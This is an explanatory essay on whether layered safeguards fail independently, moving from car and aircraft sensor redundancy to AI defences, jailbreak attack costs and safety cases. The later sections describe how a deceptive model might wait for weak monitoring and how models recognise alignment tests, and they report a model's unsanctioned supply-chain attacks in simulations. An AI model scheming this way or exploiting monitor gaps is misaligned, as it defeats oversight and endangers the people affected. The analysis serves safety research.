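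### How navigation differs from object detection

False positions are easier to recognise than false objects because a vehicle's position changes smoothly. EASA treats a jump between successive positions as a possible sign of spoofing if the aircraft would have needed a physically impossible speed to make it. A car can't reject a pedestrian for appearing suddenly, since a real one may step out from behind a van.

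An aircraft's navigation systems also all estimate its position, so pilots can check GPS against a beacon or ask a controller. Camera and lidar measurements overlap less, which made Hallyburton's false-distance attack possible.

Aircraft crews usually have more time than cars do. At cruising altitude, they may have minutes to check their position, while a car at 50 km/h reaches a van sixty metres ahead in just over four seconds. But cars can slow down or stop when their sensors disagree, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

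The aviation evidence is limited mainly because the attackers mostly aren't trying to harm airliners. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from CANSO, an association of air traffic control organisations, says nobody is targeting civil operators directly. In Business Standard's *Rising GPS interference incidents raise safety concerns for pilots* (2025), an IATA official calls airlines "just bystanders" to military activity. Airlines' experience is good evidence that separate backups can withstand an attack on one sensor, even when it affects many aircraft at once. It is much weaker evidence about an adaptive attacker, who might also jam the radio beacons a particular flight was about to use.

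Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which the attacker spoofed a car's GPS only at moments when the false signal could override the car's more reliable position data. The resulting error was enough to take the car off the road, even though its software combined GPS with other sensors. The attacker has to find those moments from outside the car, and Zhang and colleagues note that he can often control the false position only to within metres.

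## Whether layered AI safeguards fail independently

Companies that build AI models defend their safeguards with much the same argument that car makers use for combining sensors. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cites aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving vehicles as precedents. The company thinks any single measure is unlikely to make AI safe, so it layers several, and "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". In training, it teaches a model safety values, how to handle conflicting instructions and how to resist hostile inputs. Other layers, such as monitoring and information security, protect the model once it is in use. OpenAI acknowledges that every safeguard has gaps, but expects layering to reduce the odds that a failure or an attack gets past them all.

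This is defence in depth, and it has become the usual approach. In an update for policymakers, the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes developers adopting it to limit the impact when one safeguard fails. The next edition (2026) illustrates the idea with a "Swiss cheese diagram", according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Each layer is a slice with holes, and a threat gets through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth as protection against misuse. In July 2026, after incidents with a model built to work for long periods, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt its safety system around the same principle.

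The argument has three premises: every layer is imperfect, the layers fail for different reasons, and harm occurs only if they all fail. Hardly anyone disputes the first. Developers can make the third true by letting any layer stop a dangerous output on its own, just as a car can brake when either its camera or its lidar detects a van. Showing that the layers fail for different reasons is much harder. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends that layers use partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component can't defeat them all.

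### How much a second layer adds

Dung and Mai show how much depends on the second premise by comparing one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. But if they always fail in the same cases, the risk is still 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

Real safeguards will usually be somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that receive the same input. If the first lets through a share p₁ of attacks and the second a share p₂, then

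P(both let it through) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product rule's prediction. The second is the covariance from the calculations for cameras and lidars, written in terms of the correlation ρ. If each layer lets through 10% of attacks and the correlation is 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, compared with 1% if the layers were independent. The second layer stops 45% of the attacks that get past the first, while a developer who assumed independence would expect it to stop 90%.

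Improving both layers doesn't solve the problem if the correlation stays the same:

| Each layer lets through | Both, if independent | Both, with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | about 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | about 0.05% |

If two layers each let through a share p of attacks and their failures have correlation ρ, the second lets through a share p + ρ(1 − p) of whatever got past the first, which is never less than ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, adding a second layer of the same quality can at best halve the number of successful attacks. A correlation of 0.024 made joint misses 25 times as frequent as if they failed independently for sensors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand, but it would barely matter for two layers that each let through 10% of attacks. Together they would let through 1.2% instead of 1%.

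OpenAI claims only that stacking safeguards reduces the odds of failure. This is true if a new layer stops something the others would miss and doesn't interfere with them. It is a much stronger claim that several mediocre safeguards add up to a very strong one, because that depends on how correlated their failures are.

### Seven techniques and the conditions that defeat them

Dung and Mai examined whether techniques for making AI systems safe tend to fail under the same conditions. They compared seven:

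- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's responses, and developers train the model to produce responses that people rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another AI system supplies the ratings, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
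- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

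They then asked which of seven conditions would give each technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The table follows their classification.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
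| Models start early in training to pretend that they share human goals | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many other areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a result is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
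| Models behave well in training but generalise dangerously to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six, and human feedback avoids only collusion, because no second AI system supplies the ratings. These three techniques are also the cheapest to add to today's models, so a company might easily combine them and get much less protection than it would expect from three safeguards.

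The techniques with different weaknesses are harder to use. As far as Dung and Mai know, developers have not trained any leading AI system with iterated amplification, because a person would have to break down every task. They expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to build it. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In their table, only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both. However, it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

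Some techniques may also be impossible to combine. Developers can add human feedback or representation engineering to a model that has already acquired its abilities. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and safe behavior in the same process, while Scientist AI needs a new design.

Dung and Mai's written analysis is less favourable to some techniques than the table. They write, for example, that iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion. They call the exercise exploratory and base it on argument rather than experiments, though they cite one 2024 experiment in which three standard training methods, used together, failed to remove a harmful behaviour that researchers had deliberately built into a model.

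Even an accurate table wouldn't give a joint failure rate, because two techniques that can fail under the same condition won't necessarily both do so. Suppose there is a 10% chance that models learn to pretend, that two techniques each fail half the time if they do, and that neither fails otherwise. Each technique then has a 5% chance of failing. If their failures are independent once models have learned to pretend, there is a 2.5% chance that both fail, ten times the 0.25% given by the product rule. Adding the second technique therefore halves the risk, from 5% to 2.5%. If each technique failed only a tenth of the time under that condition, adding the second would cut the risk to a tenth. To calculate how much a second technique reduces the risk, developers need to know how likely it is to fail under the shared condition.

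Several of these conditions also differ from the hazards a car meets on the road. Fog comes and goes, so engineers can record how often both sensors fail in it. But if a training method produces models that pretend to share human goals, every model trained that way may have the problem. A company's safeguards could all work for years and then fail together when it trains its first such model.

Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails in unusual circumstances over a more reliable one that fails in the usual ones. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 5% of the time. If a second safeguard also fails 5% of the time, and the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both fail together 2.6% of the time. If the second fails 20% of the time, but independently, both fail together only 1% of the time. Dung and Mai compared only techniques that shape a model during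 design or training or alter its internal workings. They consider monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls promising additional layers because these work differently.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many safeguards are themselves language models that check another model's work. A company cannot safely assume that a checker from a different supplier will make different mistakes, as Ghanem (2026) explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. Two suppliers may train their models on much of the same public text and code, start from the same base model, or use the same software tools. Under standards for independent verification, independence depends on whether the checker's organisation is separate from the developer's, but separate organisations can still use models that miss the same errors.

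Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models on 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models on 12,032 questions). When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guesses among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guesses.

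Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when their companies and designs differed. This would be a problem for developers who hope that better models will check each other more reliably, because models make fewer mistakes as they improve, but the remaining mistakes may be the ones they share. Littlewood had the same concern about hardware.

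The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it can't be used as the correlation in the formula for two layers. When safeguards can only allow or block, two that wrongly allow an attack have necessarily made the same mistake, so there is no choice of wrong answer to measure. Random guessing is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two models with nothing else in common might still choose the same one.

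Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades another. The grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Graders therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company. For the same reason, a company may underestimate a safeguard's miss rate if it uses a related model to measure it.

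In another test, up to 20 simulated employers each picked a language model at random to rank the same job applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews from 20 employers. With the models' rankings, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so their low rankings weren't necessarily mistakes. But an applicant whom one model wrongly ranked low couldn't count on the other employers' models to rank them higher.

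Choosing models that work differently reduces shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how similar the patterns in their written responses were. They then scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, using the other models' mistakes as a baseline to correct for tempting wrong answers. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different ones, where zero would mean no more agreement than chance. A developer who chose the most different models could therefore expect about half as much excess agreement, but not independence. Differences in what the responses meant predicted shared errors much less well, so two models that seem to express different views may still fail together.

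### Programs that outvote each other

Language models have also made it easy to repeat the kind of experiment that Knight and Leveson ran with human programmers. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues asked twelve models to write programs for 224 problems, using five programming languages and three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed basic checks and ran the rest on the same tests, including edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

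About 66% of pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and about 72% did so on edge cases. Changing the instructions made almost no difference, changing the programming language made a small one, and using different models helped most. But when Nogueira and colleagues inspected the faulty programs by hand, they found that even programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying error.

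In simulated majority votes, combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, which implies that independent programs would have reached roughly 0.95. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the possible gain. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30%.

Groups of five programs from one model nevertheless had a higher average reliability (0.94) than groups from different models (0.91). Reliability depends on how good the programs are as well as on how differently they fail. A developer who chose the mixed group for its diversity would have got the less reliable system, as with the crude but independent sensor.

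The figures apply to problems of medium difficulty, because Nogueira and colleagues excluded those that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences between the programs. A majority vote also needs most of the programs to be right, whereas a stack of safeguards needs only one layer to block an attack. The 44% figure therefore doesn't apply directly to safeguards, but it confirms that models from different companies don't necessarily write programs that fail independently.

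### A stack of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They attacked it with 100 harmful requests, assuming that the attacker knew the defence. Two of the safeguards examine the text of a request, and two read the model's internal activity. One is a prompt that encourages the model to refuse, and one combines the model's responses to altered copies of the request. The last is a guard model, a separate network that classifies requests and responses.

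Safeguards can "fail together" in three different senses. If a car uses a camera and lidar to detect a van, one object might hide the van from the camera while a different object hides it from the lidar. A single object might hide it from both. Or an attack might succeed against the whole car, including the fusion software that combines the sensors' data. An attacker who can do the first can't necessarily do either of the others, so researchers who test each AI safeguard with a separate attack haven't measured how often one attack gets past two safeguards.

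Without any safeguards, 74% of the attacks succeeded. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and the safeguard that combines several responses reduced it to 65%. None of the other five safeguards made a detectable difference. All seven together reduced it to 2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the guard model's 3%.

To find out what the other six could do, Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model. The results depend heavily on how one predicts the joint rate:

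| Six safeguards without the guard model | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Predicted by multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Predicted from the requests that got past all six in separate tests | 47% |
| Measured on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Measured on the best of the six alone | 65% |

The product in the first row is far too low, partly because about a quarter of the attacks failed even without safeguards. Each separate rate already includes those failures, so multiplying the rates counts them six times. The second prediction avoids this but is still too low. Chance may explain part of the difference, since a request counts as stopped if the attack failed in any one of the six separate tests. The six layers together outperformed the best single layer by only 7 percentage points. In four tests with pairs of safeguards, no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

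When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, the 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. But two separate rounds of attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, because the model was easy to exploit for some harmful requests and not for others. Accounting for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. The test therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a flaw. However, Eckhardt and Lee showed that shared difficulty is enough to make the product rule fail, so a developer can't ignore the correlation even if it comes from the requests rather than the safeguards.

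A high correlation can also mean that two safeguards did nothing. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same 800 attacks to every safeguard, the results for two of them had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither safeguard had blocked any attacks, so the model's own responses determined both sets of results.

Adding layers made the model refuse more harmless requests. When the safeguards were tested separately on 100 harmless requests, at least one led to a refusal in 60 cases. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. On another set of harmless requests, it refused 398 out of 400. A car that brakes when any sensor detects something involves the same trade-off, but here it is severe enough to make the model nearly useless. To attract customers, a company would have to loosen or remove some of the layers, which could let more attacks through.

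These figures don't show how the much larger models and safeguards now in commercial use would perform. They also varied with the attack and the model. The guard model let through 19% under a second type of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the stack, without the guard model, on Llama-2, which refuses harmful requests more readily. Only about 6% of attacks succeeded, but the separate tests had predicted about 1%. On both models, separate tests made the stack look stronger than it was. OpenAI says it tests its safeguards both individually and end to end, and only the end-to-end test measures the joint rate directly.

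### Checks that don't rely on a language model

If language models share blind spots, a different kind of check may add more than another model would. Ghanem proposes a way to measure the shared blind spots of a builder that writes software and a checker that looks for flaws in it. If the checker misses 10% of flaws from other sources but 30% of this builder's flaws, the ratio is 3, and flaws get past the pair three times as often as they would if the two were independent. This ratio is the same quantity as the factor c in Mobileye's 2017 argument, and a developer can estimate it by planting known flaws.

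Ghanem argues that fixed-rule programs and mathematical proofs that software meets its specification can restore independence for the types of flaw they cover. They don't learn from the same data as the builder, so there is no reason to expect them to make the same mistakes. But they can't detect errors in the specification itself, and Ghanem leaves that judgement to people. A person is not automatically independent, because someone who reads the model's verdict before forming an opinion may repeat its mistake.

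One recent measurement supports mixing different kinds of check. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Yang found that a rule-based check and a language model together missed 1.3% of the AI agents' actions they should have blocked. That is close to the product of their separate miss rates, which is the rate expected if they fail independently. Two language models together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if they fail independently. No attacker adapted to the checks in this test, so the low joint miss rate may not hold against someone who searches for actions that both checks miss.

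## Attack cost as a measure of layered AI safeguards

Even if layered safeguards don't fail independently, a developer can still justify them by arguing that getting past all of them takes more work than most attackers will put in. Experts can test this by attacking the complete system and recording how long they need, without knowing how correlated the layers' failures are.

Layers that share causes of failure can still be worth having. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a US bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more. These failures were far from independent, since they happened in the same accident, but the fourth mechanism, a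 simple switch, held and prevented a catastrophe. However, nobody was trying to set the bomb off. A saboteur with time to study it would have worked on the switch, and attack cost measures how much time the saboteur would have needed.

### Hours and dollars

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes attacks on two leading systems released six months apart. Both attacks produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Institute links the increase to added layers of safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, and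 to faster repair of known jailbreaks.

Two tests are weak evidence for a factor of 40. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Xander Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". If an expert were equally likely to succeed in every minute of work, luck alone would make the attack times for two equally strong systems differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons.

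Davies gives other figures that suggest the progress is real but uneven. On one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes the gains mainly to investment in safeguards rather than to more capable models. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

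According to OpenAI's 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5, the Institute's experts spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. The earlier seven-hour test used requests on a different subject, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards have weakened. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying the final version.

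OpenAI also had outside red-teamers, people who act as attackers, test the cyber safeguards. It reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak verified in those campaigns. It does not report how many hours the red-teamers spent, so readers cannot judge how extensive the search was.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures attack cost in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known types of jailbreak and ran the same attacks on four models. It calculated what an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

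| Target | Requests | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time |
| Leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours of expert time |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours of expert time |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Several fields, including biological and cyber | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | The same | Under $300 |
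| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | The same | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The dollar figures cover an automated search by someone with little skill, so they can't be converted into expert hours. FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. It also warns that its tests did not include every attack, so someone may find a cheaper way into the two strongest models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got one of those two, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks, though this may have happened before FAR.AI's tests.

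None of these tests isolates the contribution of layering. A developer could measure it with the cost ratio used for sensors, by comparing the cost of attacking the whole stack with the cost of attacking its strongest layer. If breaking the strongest layer takes six hours and breaking the stack takes seven, the other layers together add a sixth to the attack time. They may add even less, as in the seven-safeguard stack around Vicuna-7B.

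### Safeguards compared with sensors

A camera and a lidar measure different physical quantities, but many AI safeguards process the same text. A filter that checks requests and a model trained to refuse harmful ones both work from the attacker's words, so one wording may get past both, as one shaped object can fool two sensors. A filter on the model's responses has an advantage because the attacker controls those only indirectly. But if the filter is a less capable model, it may not be able to interpret everything the main model can. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model can therefore be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the filter too.

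As with sensors, the number of layers doesn't show how many an attacker has to defeat. OpenAI monitors GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse in two tiers. A fast classifier picks out cybersecurity content and passes it to a second model, which blocks high-risk responses. This presumably saves computing power, but the second tier never examines what the first doesn't pass on. An attacker therefore has to get past only one of the two tiers, as with a car that brakes only when both sensors detect a van. The attacker also has to overcome the model's own training to refuse, which can stop the attack even if the monitor fails.

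Repeating an attack takes far less effort in software than on the road. Attacking a car with a laser takes a person and a device each time, whereas a universal jailbreak is what FAR.AI calls a "reusable key". If a jailbreak takes seven hours to develop and attackers use it a thousand times, the expert work averages 25 seconds per use. An altered traffic cone can also affect many cars, but only those that pass it, while people anywhere can use a jailbreak on the day someone posts it online.

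Some jailbreaks also work on more than one model. The guest on CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open models and that later worked on leading systems. An attacker can develop such a jailbreak on his own computer, where the company he plans to attack can't see his failed attempts.

A remote attacker can often fail many times with little consequence, even when he has to test against the real system. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. If he can make 3,000 attempts unnoticed, he has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt instead required a visit to the roadside with a 5% chance of being caught, he would have only about a 2% chance of succeeding before being caught.

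Software can now do much of this searching. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, the hours an expert needs will become a less accurate measure of attack cost.

### Making repetition expensive

Developers can reply that an attacker has these advantages only if he is anonymous and has unlimited attempts, and that they don't have to allow either. When an account shows enough suspicious activity, OpenAI may send it for automated or human review, then restrict or ban it. Users who want help with riskier security work must verify their identity.

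Suppose each attempt still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, but also a 1% chance of getting the account banned. Each account then gives the attacker about a 9% chance of success, so he will need 11 accounts on average. That barely slows him down if accounts are free and anonymous, but it is a serious obstacle if each requires a different verified identity. Rate limits add to the obstacle, since at 1,000 requests a day, someone with one account would need 300 days to make 300,000 requests, which gives the company many more opportunities to notice him.

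These checks also use information that other layers don't. An identity check doesn't depend on the text of a request, so no wording can defeat it, although a stolen identity can. An account review can cover weeks of activity and take place long after a filter has let a request through. These layers probably share fewer weaknesses with a text filter than a second text filter would, much as radar shares fewer weaknesses with a camera than a second camera does.

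Monitoring works best against harmful projects that take many requests. If each request independently has a 2% chance of triggering a review, a project of 100 requests has an 87% chance of triggering at least one. But a jailbreak that makes one request look harmless may do the same for the next 99, in which case 100 requests are little more likely to trigger a review than one. Banning an attacker also doesn't take back dangerous instructions they have already received.

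Rapid repair, like software updates for cars, forces attackers to repeat the design work. If the company blocks a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop after 50 uses instead of 1,000, the development time per use rises from 25 seconds to more than eight minutes. The company first has to know about the jailbreak, which is why AI Frontiers calls for better ways for outside researchers to report their findings. A company can also withdraw a model. AI Frontiers says the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber tasks. Anthropic, which developed the model, has since made it available again.

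None of this works for open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply undo a model's refusal training and switch off any monitors, and that the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls.

An attacker can also choose a different model, so FAR.AI argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest model he can reach. If he can jailbreak one model for $58, a safeguard that costs $14,000 to defeat on another protects only against uses for which the weaker model isn't good enough. The Institute makes the more limited argument that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the time when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare.

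### When the AI system is the adversary

All these costs concern misuse by people outside the company. Developers may also want layers to protect against an AI system that works against its safeguards. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers both threats. It recommends that a developer arguing that its control measures are sufficient assume that some users and some models will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe.

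Hours and money are a much better measure of an attack's difficulty for a human attacker than for an AI model. A human has limited time and money, and may give up if an attack takes more of either than it is worth to them. A model doesn't pay for its computing time, and many copies may be running at once. 10,000 copies can do seven hours of combined work in about two and a half seconds. The model may also already have access to systems that an outsider would have to break into.

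A model can act harmfully without being jailbroken, and the hours it takes to jailbreak it don't measure how often it will do so. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or services the target relies on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did.

For a hostile model, the more relevant cost is the risk of losing its chance to act. Suppose monitors detect 90% of harmful actions. A person who loses only an account each time he is caught needs ten attempts on average to succeed. A model that developers shut down the first time they catch it has a 10% chance of succeeding. But a model that pretends to share human goals could wait for a situation in which the monitors detect only 10% of harmful actions, just as an attacker on the road can wait for low sun.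 Developers therefore need to know the detection rate in the worst situation the model could exploit, and whether they would really shut the model down after catching it.

Tests of a hostile model are also harder to interpret than attacks by paid experts, because the model may hold back to appear safe. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that GPT-5.5 recognised an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. It found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, but OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested complicates some of the results.

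Testers can play the model's part themselves instead of relying on its cooperation, but they then have to guess which attacks it would choose, and when. The UK AI Security Institute published a case study in November 2026 on how that choice can make tests of monitors misleading.

### What a safety case would have to state

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues want it to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. A figure of seven expert hours is not enough to show this by itself. Suppose each person who jailbreaks a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. To keep the year's risk at 0.1%, the developer can allow only one person to succeed. The developer would have to argue that seven hours of work will stop everyone else who might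 try, which requires evidence about the attackers as well as the safeguards.

A developer that relies on layered safeguards has to test the whole stack in the form that users will encounter. The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 comes from a version that OpenAI later changed, so it doesn't show how hard the final one is to defeat. Ee and colleagues recommend "multiple independent measures" for the most important categories of safety work. A developer that claims its measures are independent should support the claim with results from testing them together.

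The developer would also have to specify the attackers' skill, budget and access, and the requests they might make. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts did. But there may be many attackers, and Clymer and colleagues warn that testers may put less effort into finding jailbreaks than users do collectively. If 10,000 users each spent an hour trying, their combined time would be more than 1,400 times that of a seven-hour test. Most of them would be less skilled than the testers, but any one who succeeded could share the jailbreak with the rest.

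The cost of a first successful attack and the cost of repeating it should be separate figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that makes a similar distinction. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from zero to three. Two other scores cover how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, and how many kinds of cyberattack it works for. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Even a final version would rate jailbreaks already found, so a developer would still have to estimate the cost of finding a new one.

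A safety case also needs a date, because the attack cost can drop suddenly. Once someone publishes a jailbreak that took seven hours to develop, the next attacker may need only minutes. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators reassess a system before extending its approved period of use, and that auditors revoke approval earlier if new evidence undermines the case. For a case based on attack cost, a faster or less expensive attack would be such evidence.

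Existing practice covers only some of this. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), companies describe setting capability thresholds and adding safeguards when a model reaches them. These thresholds determine when a model needs more protection, but not how much of an attacker's effort that protection should withstand. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 comes closer. It discusses types of attacker, describes tests of the final version and gives one figure for expert time. It concludes that the cyber safeguards reduce the risks sufficiently, but doesn't set a minimum attack cost or give the cost of repeating an attack.

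The UK AI Security Institute addressed this problem more directly in 2025, publishing principles for evaluating safeguards in February and an example of a safety case against misuse in May. FAR.AI has proposed a minimal standard, a set of attacks that every leading model should withstand. The standard is based entirely on defences that some developers already use, so a model that fails it is vulnerable to attacks that others can stop. A new attack could still defeat a model that passes, so its developer would need separate evidence of what finding one would cost.
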